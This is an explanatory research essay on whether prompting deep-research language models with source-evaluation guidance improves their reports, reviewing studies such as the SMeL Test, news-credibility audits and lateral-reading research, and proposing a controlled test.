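# Asking language models to apply what they know about judging sources, and what it does for research reports

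## The proposal, and what it would take to test it

Deep research systems are language models that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. The report's value depends a good deal on its sources. A cited source may be a statistical agency's own release or a marketing blog that copied its figure from another blog. Language models can explain that difference well when asked, so writing the explanation into the prompt is an easy change that might improve the reports.

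In April 2025, Alex Lawsen, who then worked on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the case for this in a short blog post. He had seen many people who were unimpressed by deep research, often because "the models are too credulous of low-quality sources". He thought this was easy to fix. He would give an intern with the same fault a quick rundown on source quality and tell them to try again. A language model should already have that information, since guides to judging sources are all over the internet, and Lawsen would send the intern to Claude or Gemini for it.

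The complaint had some basis. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) reports that, on six queries whose answers the testers knew, OpenAI's tool often chose company blogs or pages built to rank in search engines over authoritative sources. OpenAI itself warned in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that the tool might struggle with "distinguishing authoritative information from rumors".

Lawsen's remedy splits the job between two models. The first is a Claude chat loaded with standing instructions and reference files, one named SOURCE_HIERARCHY and the others covering style, output formats and context. It asks the user what they want, asks clarifying questions and writes a research brief, often a page or more long. The user then pastes the brief into a deep research system from OpenAI or Google, which carries out the research. This is appealing partly because hardly anyone would write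 a page-long prompt by hand each time. Lawsen's *My current Claude Projects*, from the month before, includes a simpler prompt generator based on the same diagnosis. Its instructions describe reasoning models as poor at choosing sources by default and call for a clear order of priority.

Lawsen cites "a fair bit of experimentation" and invites readers to send in their results, but gives no numbers and doesn't compare reports written with and without the brief. Even if reports written from the brief were clearly better, the cause would be uncertain, because the brief also adds context, structure and formatting instructions. One early user found that the generated prompt referred by name to a reference file that the research system couldn't see. OpenAI Forum's *Exploring Deep Research* (2025), from the same month, passes on different advice from OpenAI staff, also without numbers, which is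 to state the objective clearly and otherwise leave the model free. The writer had been using model-written prompts of more than 1,000 words and took the advice as a correction.

### How a system gets from a question to a report

*Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the work into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. For source quality, it helps to divide the work into smaller steps, separated at the points where a good source can be lost.

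The system first turns the question into search queries. A search tool returns a list of results for each query, usually with a title, an address and some text from the page. The system may open some of those pages. It weighs what it has read, decides which claims to make, writes the text and attaches citations. It may search again after these steps, but more often does so along the way. OpenAI's published sample traces alternate between searching, browsing and short notes on what to try next, and a run takes 5 to 30 minutes.

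In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 searches per question, each returning five results with up to 10,000 characters of page text. It saw a median of 12 different documents per question and cited six. Although these were everyday questions with fairly short answers, the agent still had a real choice of sources, but from a small pool.

Research systems often cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that all five systems whose browsing the researchers could observe mostly cited pages they had seen only in search results. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) ran an agent on Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 that could fetch pages but never did in 18 reports, which cited an average of 35 sources each. Search tools may return long extracts, so a system may have read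 part of a page it didn't open. But a system that works this way judges most of its sources only on the text the search tool returned.

Larger products divide the steps among several models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the work and hands subtasks to subagents. The subagents search, assess the results and report back. The lead agent then writes the synthesis, and a separate citation agent matches passages in the finished report to documents. A user's brief goes to the lead agent, but the subagents do most of the choosing among sources, so the guidance Lawsen proposes affects their choices only if the lead agent passes it on. Most of the evidence has already been chosen by the time the citation agent runs.

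### What source-evaluation guidance contains

The rules are familiar from schools and libraries. One is to prefer primary sources to secondary ones, such as a court judgment over a news story about it, or a company's filing over a blog's summary of the filing. Mike Caulfield, who devised SIFT, a widely taught method for checking web pages, turned such rules into a prompt of about 12,000 characters, which he published in full in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*. The model using it scores evidence from 1 to 5. Primary documents get a 5, academic sources 4 to 5, Wikipedia 3 to 4 as a starting point, news outlets 2 to 5 depending on reputation and method, and social media 1 to 2. Where sources conflict, primary ones take priority if their meaning is clear. State-controlled media get an asterisk and a note that they are unreliable wherever the state's interests are involved. Caulfield reports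 running close to 1,000 prompts through it and checking every line of output for about 150 of them. That is far more testing than most such prompts get, but he gives no figures for the same model without the prompt.

Another rule is to leave a website and look up what others have written about it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The historians and students mostly read down the page, looking at the logo, the domain name and the "About" text. The fact checkers read laterally, opening new tabs almost at once to see what others had written about the site. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, with the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.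 Both sites look official. Every fact checker rated the Academy more reliable, historians often wavered, and most students chose the College.

The example of the pediatricians also illustrates the rule about asking who publishes a page and why. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reduces the fact checkers' practice to three questions: who is behind the information, what is the evidence, and what do other sources say?

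A research system can apply "prefer primary sources" to search results it already has, but lateral reading requires extra searches about the publisher rather than the report's topic. A system can therefore repeat the lateral reading rule in its plan and never carry it out. Caulfield argues in *SIFT for AI* that long lists of things to think about served students badly, and that short lists of things to do, such as looking the publisher up on Wikipedia, worked much better. He is writing about classrooms, and nobody should assume the point carries over to models. If it does, "search for the publisher's name before citing an unfamiliar site" would be better guidance than "consider the credibility of the publisher".

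### Three meanings of "knowing"

Lawsen's argument depends on the premise that the model already knows how to evaluate sources. This could mean that the model can state the rule, that it judges a particular source correctly when asked about it directly (*recognition*), or that its judgement changes what it searches for, believes, writes or cites (*use*). The premise is plausible in the first sense, but better reports require the third.

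gille-ai's *Deep research* includes a user's account of a ChatGPT deep research report on a house in Sweden that cited a page from the site Radio Islam. ChatGPT itself described the site as "one of the most radical far-right antisemitic websites on the internet" and urged the user to treat it with great scepticism. The facts taken from the page appear to have been correct. Even so, the model could evidently judge the site correctly, and that judgement had no effect on the citation.

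One of the failures FutureSearch describes may be similar. Asked for the size of the alternative meat market in 2023, OpenAI's tool reported finding and reading the authoritative report from the Good Food Institute, an industry nonprofit, which put it at $6.4 billion. The tool then answered $7.2 billion, from a weaker source. It may have failed to apply what it knows about judging sources. But the problem may instead have been in reading the report, since FutureSearch says the tool did not extract the right figure from it, and a rule about source quality would not fix that.

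People, too, can know how to judge sources and still judge them badly. Historians evaluate documents for a living, yet in Wineburg and McGrew's study their conclusions about the College's website scored an average of 0.7 out of 2, while the fact checkers scored a perfect 2. Teaching the procedure helps only partly. Breakstone and colleagues gave 87 college students four one-hour lessons, and on a test about a climate-denial website, the number who looked beyond the site rose from 3 to 67. Of those 67, only 36 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 either judged it credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. A test that only checks whether a model follows its guidance could overrate the guidance for the same reason.

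### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much guidance could do. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that for 80% of the claims in a report, a good source is *reachable*: it exists, the search tool can return it for a sensible query and the system can open it. When a good source is reachable, the model recognises it as good 95% of the time. When it recognises one, it uses it 60% of the time, and otherwise rests the claim on something worse. The share of claims with a good source behind them is the product,

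0.80 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.456,

or about 46%. Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent. (It does ignore claims that land on a good source by luck.)

Overall, 54% of claims end up badly supported. For 20% of all claims, no good source was reachable; for 4%, the model failed to recognise one; and for 30%, it recognised one but did not use it. Guidance that raises the use of recognised good sources from 60% to 90% would increase the share of well-supported claims from 46% to 68%. Perfect use would increase it to 76%. Perfect recognition, with use still at 60%, would add about two percentage points.

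| Invented case | Reachable | Recognised | Used | Claims resting on a good source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 80% | 95% | 60% | 46% |
| Guidance raises use | 80% | 95% | 90% | 68% |
| Perfect use | 80% | 95% | 100% | 76% |
| Weak search tool, no guidance | 40% | 95% | 60% | 23% |
| Weak search tool, same guidance | 40% | 95% | 90% | 34% |

With the weaker search tool, the same guidance adds 11 points instead of 23, and two in three claims still lack a good source. If a newer model recognised good sources and already used them 95% of the time, even perfect guidance would add less than four points to the first case. Such guidance therefore helps only when a model recognises good sources but fails to use them. Knowing only that a system cites bad sources isn't enough to tell whether guidance will help.

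Real systems do run into limits like this. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that could run on a personal device. Showing it 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 0.45 to 0.58. Yet the measure that also counted whether the right sources were there at all stayed near 0.22, because retrieval limited it. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found about 21% of the papers that experts had cited in their own surveys of a topic, and a retest with three current agents reached at most 25%. Those figures may not reflect limits on reach alone, since a better query might have found some of the missing papers. In the terms of the example, a better query counts as use, and guidance might prompt it. Separating reach from use requires a record of what the system was shown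 and what it then did. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) takes this approach. For 540 questions that each had a single target paper, the researchers checked whether the paper appeared in the agent's results and, separately, whether the agent tried to open it.

### The comparison that would test it

To test this, one model would produce reports on the same set of questions, using the same search tool, under three conditions: no source-evaluation guidance, guidance that the model wrote from its own general knowledge, and guidance that a knowledgeable person wrote.

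Comparing the first two conditions tests Lawsen's claim directly. Self-written guidance adds no information that the model lacked, so any improvement must come from having the rules in front of it while it works. The human-written condition helps to interpret a null result. If the human guide helps and the model's own guide does not, then the model's guide left something out or put it badly. If neither helps, the model may be ignoring the guidance, already doing what it asks, or failing to get good sources from the search tool. Lawsen's own set-up falls between the two kinds of guidance, because a person assembled the reference files and a model turned them into the brief. Researchers have already compared no instructions, self-written ones and human-written ones on other kinds of task, in the benchmark *SkillsBench* (2026) and in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which presents an agent that writes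 its own instructions and scores it on existing benchmarks. *SkillsBench* adds a useful precaution by having one session write the instructions and a fresh one do the task, so that the second session sees none of the first one's reasoning.

The test has to give every condition the same brief and vary only the paragraph on sources, because comparing a full Lawsen brief with a one-line question would measure the effect of the whole brief. The no-guidance condition should preferably include a paragraph of equal length on an unrelated topic, in case longer prompts alone make a model work harder.

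Deciding what to measure is harder. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) provides two measures: document utilisation, the number of documents cited divided by the number retrieved, and citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them. Neither measures the quality of the documents, and even a content farm can fully support a claim. So the test also needs people to rate the cited sources without knowing which condition produced them. They should not use the hierarchy set out in the guidance, or their ratings will measure how well the system followed it. Anthropic's graders check whether a report used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. That is a reasonable criterion, but a prompt reading "prefer primary sources" could satisfy it without making the report more accurate. Some questions should therefore have known answers, so that accuracy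 can be checked directly. The test should also count the claims in each report, since a system can raise its share of well-supported claims by making fewer of them.

Benchmarks that supply the documents, such as the SMeL Test, remove searching, which makes recognition and use easier to isolate. A test on full reports has to include searching, which adds a lot of noise. Sharma and Suchdev's experiment is the closest model for such a test. They asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, adding either a sentence about growth, a sentence about resilience, or nothing. They ran each version six times and saved the queries, the sources returned and the sources cited. The added sentences named a topic and gave no advice on sources, so their effect doesn't bear on Lawsen's claim, but the variation between reports matters for testing it. On average, any two of the Anthropic agent's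 reports shared 5% of their cited sources. The OpenAI agent, built on gpt-5.6-terra, drew 94% of its citations from the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, whatever the prompt.

Either pattern could make a careless test misleading. With the first agent, one report from before the guidance and one from after would differ almost completely even if the guidance had no effect. The second agent already relied on primary documents, at least for two companies that publish many of them, so guidance could hardly have improved its choice of sources. A sound test would need questions on subjects where search results include many poor sources but good ones can still be found. It would also need enough repeated runs to distinguish a change in sources from the normal variation between runs. Six runs per condition may well be too few, as Sharma and Suchdev acknowledge of their own study.

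## Whether models can judge sources when asked directly

Published research doesn't yet provide a measured recognition rate to replace the 95% in the worked example. Nearly all tests of recognition use news outlets. Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) publish credibility ratings for thousands of news sites, which researchers can compare with a model's answers. Research reports also cite company blogs, statistical agencies and trade associations, for which comparable ratings are scarce.

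A model may know an outlet by reputation, as most readers know Reuters, or it may have to judge an unfamiliar page by its contents. Models writing reports probably have to judge unfamiliar pages more often, because search results are full of sites that few people have heard of, but the evidence on judging by reputation is stronger.

### Rating an outlet from its name

The broadest test is an audit by Yang and Menczer (2023), *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. The first version tested only ChatGPT, and the version published in 2025 covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For each of 7,523 news sites, the models received only the domain name, such as reuters.com, and had to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or return −1 if they had no knowledge of it. The audit compared these ratings with scores that Lin and colleagues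 compiled in 2023 by combining six existing sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's.

All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites, and on those the average rank correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' was 0.50, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.79. Yang and Menczer suspect the models are summarising descriptions of outlets from training data they largely share. If so, asking a second model to check the first one's rating of a site adds little.

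A correlation of 0.50 is mediocre, but human raters don't agree perfectly either. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC's ratings and NewsGuard's.

Within each company's range, the larger models more often returned −1 instead of a rating, mainly for less popular sites. The smaller models made more mistakes in the 200 cases that Yang and Menczer checked by hand. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose site is aldf.org. A missing rating is much better for a research system than an invented one, because it can at least trigger a search.

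Relative to the expert scores, seven of the nine models also favoured left-leaning sites over right-leaning ones, across 2,683 sites with a known partisan audience in the United States. The ratings depended partly on the role given in the prompt. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican generally shifted its ratings towards that side, while telling it that it was an independent brought them closer to the expert scores than giving it no role.

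Asking for a bare rating may understate what a model knows. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked several older models to classify outlets' factual reporting as low, mixed or high from the name alone. The best model was right 56.5% of the time, slightly worse than always answering "high", and GPT-3.5 was right 51% of the time. But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 18 narrower questions about each outlet and trained a simple classifier on its answers, the classifier was right 80.6% of the time. Some of that gain must come from the training, which showed the classifier how MBFC's labels relate to the answers. Still, the answers evidently contained information that the one-word ratings did not.

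All of these models are now old, and there are few newer results. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on the benchmark Learn2Discern. The models' own ratings of news sources correlated with Lin and colleagues' scores at 0.41. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to sort 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility from its own knowledge. It got 56% right, compared with 33% for guessing. That figure isn't comparable with the older ones, because half of the sites launched after December 2024 and the study doesn't give a separate score for the other half, which were established outlets. Neither study covers the models released since the summer of 2026. Those may well do better, but Yang and Menczer warn against assuming so, because neither size nor extra reasoning reliably improved the ratings in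 their audit.

### Judging a page from what is on it

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did less well on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable. All three models were more likely to call a reliable site unreliable if it leaned right. They correctly classified over 90% of the sites that MBFC rated high or low on its three-level scale, but they differed on the medium ones. GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium sites unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

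Choosing between two labels is easier than ranking thousands of sites, so this result is less of an improvement over a correlation of 0.50 than it looks. Homepages also usually show the outlet's name, so the models may have been recalling reputations here as well. When asked to explain their verdicts, they described the unreliable sites with words such as "sensationalism" and "conspiracy". The sources people complain about in deep research reports are closer to a marketing blog that misquotes a market-size figure in sober prose, which has neither.

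For *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (2025), Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues collected 352 articles from 34 Italian news publishers and removed anything that identified the publisher or author. GPT-4o and human annotators then answered the same questions about each article, based on criteria from the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that rates news sites. The researchers measured agreement between GPT-4o and the humans with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They counted only articles on which the humans agreed with each other.

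GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.71 on whether an article negatively targeted a person or group, but only 0.21 on how biased the article was and 0.17 on how sensational its language was. When they disagreed, GPT-4o was usually harsher. Reducing the four answer options to two raised kappa to 0.48 for bias and 0.55 for sensational language. The researchers present this as a better prompt, but they merged the existing answers rather than asking GPT-4o again. The improvement therefore shows that GPT-4o and the annotators agreed more on the broad category than on degree, which is a reason not to put much weight on a model's fine-grained source scores.

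The study also left out the criteria that a fact checker has to look beyond the article to judge, including who owns and funds the outlet, what its accuracy policies are, and whether another reliable outlet covered the same event.

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested vision-language models, which can read images, on screenshots of a news article. The test kept the article the same, changed the masthead and asked the models whether this was a credible news source. For the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of "yes" against "no" ranged from about 550 to 1 under the *New York Times* masthead to about 1 to 100 under the *National Enquirer*'s. The model's ordering of outlets correlated with MBFC's ratings at 0.88, but the test covered only eight outlets, all famous, and the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1. The model also rated the *Daily Mail* as credible, while MBFC gives it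 a low rating.

Liao and Cao then wrote a well-sourced version of each article, which cited named people and public records, and a badly sourced version, which relied on anonymous sources and sensational framing. The masthead affected the model's credibility judgement about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. On average, the model judged badly sourced articles credible under a respected masthead, but did not judge well-sourced articles credible under a tabloid one. Yet when asked whether an article cited specific named sources, the model followed the text and almost ignored the masthead, so it could recognise good sourcing but gave it too little weight when judging credibility.

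A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the extent to which the outlet's name overrode the content by 89%. This is encouraging for Lawsen's idea because the sentence added no information about sourcing. But the test used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a yes-or-no question about a single page. Liao and Cao also note that Khan and colleagues, in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), found source preferences in text-only models that persisted despite instructions to ignore them. Under most source-evaluation guidance, a model should also consider the publisher, so the guidance would have to correct how much weight the model gives the name relative to the content, rather than have it ignore the name.

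Eldifrawi and colleagues show that a model can learn much more from several pages than from one. GPT-5.5 classified 59% of sites correctly when given a site's name and up to five of its articles. Their own system, which was not given the name, reached 88% across their 300 sites and 92% on the 60 with new content. It used an older model, Llama 3.3, to check each article against evidence from a Google search and to label it for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. A decision tree trained on MBFC's ratings then combined the labels into a verdict. A paragraph of guidance can't supply the search evidence or the training.

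The system made no errors on sites for which it had eight or more articles. Its dataset contained only one article from Fox News, which happened to be neutral and accurate, so the system rated the outlet highly credible, whereas MBFC rates it low. A research system often has only one page from a site, or part of one, which is rarely enough to judge the publisher.

### Reputations that expire, and sources that are good for some claims only

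A model's memory of an outlet comes from text written before its training ended. If a respected site changes hands and starts publishing mostly filler, a model that rates it by name will keep rating it highly until a newer model replaces it. Eldifrawi and colleagues allowed for changes in quality by giving recent articles more weight. An article from the year before a site's latest one counted half as much, one from two years before counted a third as much, and so on. This raised accuracy modestly, from 83% to 88%. Many of their sites had probably not changed much, and the weighting would matter more for those that had.

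Even an up-to-date rating doesn't show which subjects a source is reliable on. A company's annual filing, for example, is a strong source for its revenue but a weak one for whether its product is better than a competitor's. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, limit their trust in a source to the subjects it is reliable on. In one experiment, two people in a fictional village forecast the river level each week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations for local events, such as goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground as the cause of a summer fever. The models rated how likely each explanation was to be true, from 0 to 100.

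Five of the six models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 more points when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. This could be partly because the models gave spiritual explanations almost no credence to begin with, so Guan reran the test in a village where everyone believes spirits exist. The gap between natural and spiritual explanations persisted in four of the five models. The sixth model, Llama 3.3, trusted the better forecaster on further river levels and little else. The models also trusted the forecaster less, even on natural causes, if he credited his success to a river spirit instead of a measuring post.

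So current models don't treat reliability as a single score, and guidance that asks "is this a good source for this claim?" can build on a distinction they already make. There is no way to check whether they set the limits correctly, because the story never reveals the true causes. Another of Guan's experiments suggests that the limits depend partly on vocabulary. The models read meaningless statements, phrased in either New Age or physics language and attributed to a physicist or a spiritual leader. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt format, they found the New Age phrasing more credible from the spiritual leader, and in 10 of 12 they found the physics phrasing more credible from the physicist. Models might likewise give too much credit to a weak source that uses the right technical language.

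### Which sources guidance can help with

Lawsen's premise holds for well-known news outlets, as long as the task is to tell a respected newspaper from a conspiracy site. It holds less well for middling outlets and for reliable outlets on the political right. If a site is new, small or local, or has changed since the model was trained, the model has little or no knowledge to help it follow a rule such as "prefer reputable publishers". Mujahid and colleagues also found that models made more errors on less popular outlets and on publishers outside the United States.

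When a model lacks information about a source, it may make up something plausible. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 about gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC rates low. Gemma described an established Californian charity with a published board and a four-star rating from Charity Navigator, all of which was false. Llama 3.3 rated the *Witney Gazette* only medium, partly because its name suggested a narrow local scope, whereas MBFC rates it high. Both models are small by current standards, but any model that doesn't reliably answer "I don't know" could give similar answers if instructed to assess every source's credibility.

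Poor recognition also limits the gain from better use. If the model in the worked example recognised only 60% of good sources, raising use from 60% to 90% would add 14 percentage points instead of 23.

Some rules depend less on the model's existing knowledge of a source. A model told to search for an unfamiliar publisher before citing it can find the information it lacks, provided that someone else has written about the site. To follow a rule that prefers a company's filing over a blog post about the filing, the model has to recognise the type of document, not the reputation of the blog. That is probably easier than anything in these studies, but none of them tests it, although it is the kind of judgement a research report needs most often.

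## Tests that warn the model about unreliable sources

Using sources that are hard to misjudge makes it easier to test whether models act on what they know about sources. In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction, and told every model to discard the less trustworthy ones. They report that every model could correctly say which of these sources were better when asked separately, but they give no scores for this. If that is right, the models' errors on the test come mostly from failing to apply what they know about the sources, rather than from failing to recognize which are better.

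### How the SMeL Test works

GPT-4o wrote the documents, imitating seven kinds of source. From most to least trustworthy, they are Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan (an anonymous, unmoderated forum), fanfiction.net and "Unknown" (rambling, conspiratorial texts with no named author). The documents are about US government agencies, famous crimes and natural disasters, all of them invented, so a model can't answer from memory. One pair covers a federal institute for disability prevention. The Britannica article gives its budget as $11 billion, while in the fan fiction a mother remembers reading somewhere that it was $9.5 billion.

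The model receives the relevant documents mixed in with unrelated web pages, and each document has a web address. The prompt makes consulting the documents optional. Its only guidance on judging sources is that, if the model does consult them, it should "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy".

In the first of three tasks, the model receives a single relevant document, always from a bad source, and is asked for a number that appears in it. The model should answer "I don't know". In the second task, a good source and a bad one give slightly different numbers, and the model should report the good source's number. In the third, the model writes a short factual summary from one good and one bad source, each containing a fact that the other lacks. Another language model then compares the summary with the documents, and any use of the bad source's fact counts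 as an error.

### Why the error rate depends on the task

When a bad source was the only one with an answer, most models repeated that answer almost every time. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o did so in 99% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, repeating the answer in 37% of cases for 4chan, 47% for the unattributed texts and 71% for fan fiction.

When two sources conflicted, the reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, mostly had error rates below 10%. o3's error rate was between 1% and 8%, except when Wikipedia conflicted with an unattributed text, where it was 28%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was usually below 10% but reached 29% when Wikipedia conflicted with Reddit. GPT-4o, which does not reason first, had error rates between 10% and 34%.

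Errors were again much more common in the summaries, at least for the OpenAI models. The table shows the error rates when fan fiction was the bad source. Each range covers the three good sources paired with fan fiction.

| Model | Fan fiction is the only source with an answer | Fan fiction conflicts with a good source | Fan fiction adds a fact to a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 24–28% | 30–46% |
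| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 100% | 14–28% | 77–85% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 2–7% | 34–42% |
| o3 | 100% | 3–8% | 49–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 7–16% | 7–25% |

Choosing between two sources is the easiest of these tasks because even a slight preference for Britannica over fan fiction is enough to answer correctly. Models tend to have such preferences. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that most of the 13 models it tested favoured institutions over individuals when the two disagreed.

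A preference for more trustworthy sources doesn't help when there is only one relevant source. The model has to decide that fan fiction isn't good enough and then give up the only answer available. The warning to discard "less trustworthy" sources is little help here because it doesn't specify what they should be compared with. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe it as an instruction to ignore any source that isn't unambiguously trustworthy, but the prompt they print is milder. An explicit instruction to answer "I don't know" if only fiction or anonymous posts contain the answer might have produced very different results.

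In the summaries, the good source doesn't contradict the bad source's fact, so nothing draws attention to that fact. The model is also prompted to write an "informative" passage, which is a reason to include more.

Writing a research report is more like the tests that ask for a summary or provide only one bad source than the test in which sources conflict. Many claims in a report rest on a single page, and instructions to be thorough encourage a system to keep them. The error rates below 10% therefore probably understate how often models would rely on bad sources in reports. However, the two question tasks allow only a bare answer or "I don't know", so they give no credit for explaining where a figure comes from and why it may be wrong, which a report can do.

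Gemini may have scored better on the first task because it judged the sources better, or only because it was more likely to say "I don't know". Ahdritz and Kleiman note that it also abstained more than other models when a good source was available. Running the first task with Britannica as the only source would help show which explanation is right, but the test doesn't include that version.

They also conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks, but their figures only partly support this. Reasoning clearly helped models choose between conflicting sources, but it did not reliably help them leave out a bad one. On the first task, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini were all about as bad as GPT-4o. On the summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o in all nine pairings that involved 4chan, fan fiction or an unattributed text.

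Every model trusted Reddit more than the other bad sources. In the summaries, o3 used the Reddit fact in 61% to 87% of cases and Gemini in 57% to 67%. These may not all be errors, since Ahdritz and Kleiman class forums as potentially trustworthy. Unlike fan fiction about a federal agency, Reddit might be a reasonable source for a report on how a product holds up after two years.

Some errors had little to do with source quality. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever document came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the later one. When Wikipedia and Reddit disagreed, GPT-4o was roughly 15 to 29 percentage points more accurate if Wikipedia came second. All ten models also made more errors when the good source was the *New York Times* than when it was Britannica, regardless of which bad source it was paired with. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, which may arise because a news story states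 the number less prominently than an encyclopedia entry does.

### The version with real news

Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the conflict task with real articles because language models can only approximate the style of real sites. They took 413 pairs of articles from a collection of news published mostly in 2016 and 2017. In each pair, one article came from Reuters and the other covered the same story on a site that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. A model then inserted a contradiction about a trivial detail into each pair, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, so that no model could already know the answer.

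Average error rates on the invented documents rose from 32% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 20% to 29% for GPT-4o, and from 9% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that two news articles resemble each other more than a *New York Times* article resembles a 4chan post. That would be a problem for research systems, which mostly have to choose among pages written in similar prose.

The Gemini figure is less alarming than it looks, because the test counts "I don't know" as an error when a good source is available. Gemini gave that answer 22% of the time, so it repeated the wrong detail only about 2% of the time. When pressed, it explained that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy. As Ahdritz and Kleiman say, Gemini failed to use a correct judgement. But a report that leaves out a disputed detail does much less harm than one that gets it wrong.

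### Noticing a bad source and using it anyway

In one published example, a model fails to act on its own judgement of a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to summarise an invented agency from a Wikipedia article and a piece of fan fiction. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source", and that it should use the story only with caution, perhaps if another source corroborated it. No other source did, but the model then drafted a sentence saying that the agency "may" run grants for local resilience projects, a detail found only in the story. The final summary even named a Climate Resilience Grant Program. Readers would see a plausible, mildly hedged claim with no sign that it came from fiction.

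Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common error for Gemini, whose warnings to itself faded as its reasoning went on. They think better instruction-following over long texts might fix it. The problem could easily be worse in deep research, where a system may read dozens of pages between the user's brief and the draft. If so, repeating the guidance when the writing starts might work better than giving it only at the beginning, but the SMeL Test doesn't try this.

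Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found the same pattern in newer models with a different kind of flaw. The models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for example of a company's customer retention. One source gave a confidence interval of 0.06 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, which is impossibly narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time when it was shown that claim alone and asked to review the statistics. In one published example from the full chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the source "significant weight". It estimated retention at 52% to 55%, when the suspicious source had put it at 49% and the others at about 82%.

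Pradhan and Goley also compared three warnings with no warning. A general reminder to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically changed almost nothing. The other two, an instruction to check whether each source's numbers were consistent and a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, reduced several models' trust in the impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley conclude that this was blanket scepticism, because those models also trusted valid statistics less.

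The instruction to check the numbers seems to have helped Opus 4.5 tell impossible statistics from valid ones. On a scale where 0 means siding with the other sources and 1 means adopting the dissenting estimate, the instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but that of valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. Sonnet 4.5's trust fell by about the same amount in both cases. A warning that names a specific check can evidently help some models discriminate, but a general appeal to be critical helped none of them.

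### What the SMeL Test leaves open

The SMeL Test gave every model the warning, so its results show that one sentence of warning is not enough, but not how much it helped. With the warning, o3 chose fan fiction over a good source in 3% to 8% of cases. Without it, the figure might have been 30%, or it might have been the same. Lawsen's proposal depends on how much such guidance helps, and his briefs contain far more of it than one sentence.

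Ahdritz and Kleiman acknowledge several other limits. A model might rely on fine details of style that GPT-4o's imitations lack. The models sometimes suspected that the facts were fictional, which could have changed how they treated the sources. The tasks require only short answers and short summaries, with at most two relevant documents, whereas real research involves far more sources and longer texts. They also left out sources of middling quality, such as a trade association's press release. Ashkinaze and colleagues' Learn2Discern, by contrast, measures whether models change their answers more for higher-quality sources than for lower-quality ones.

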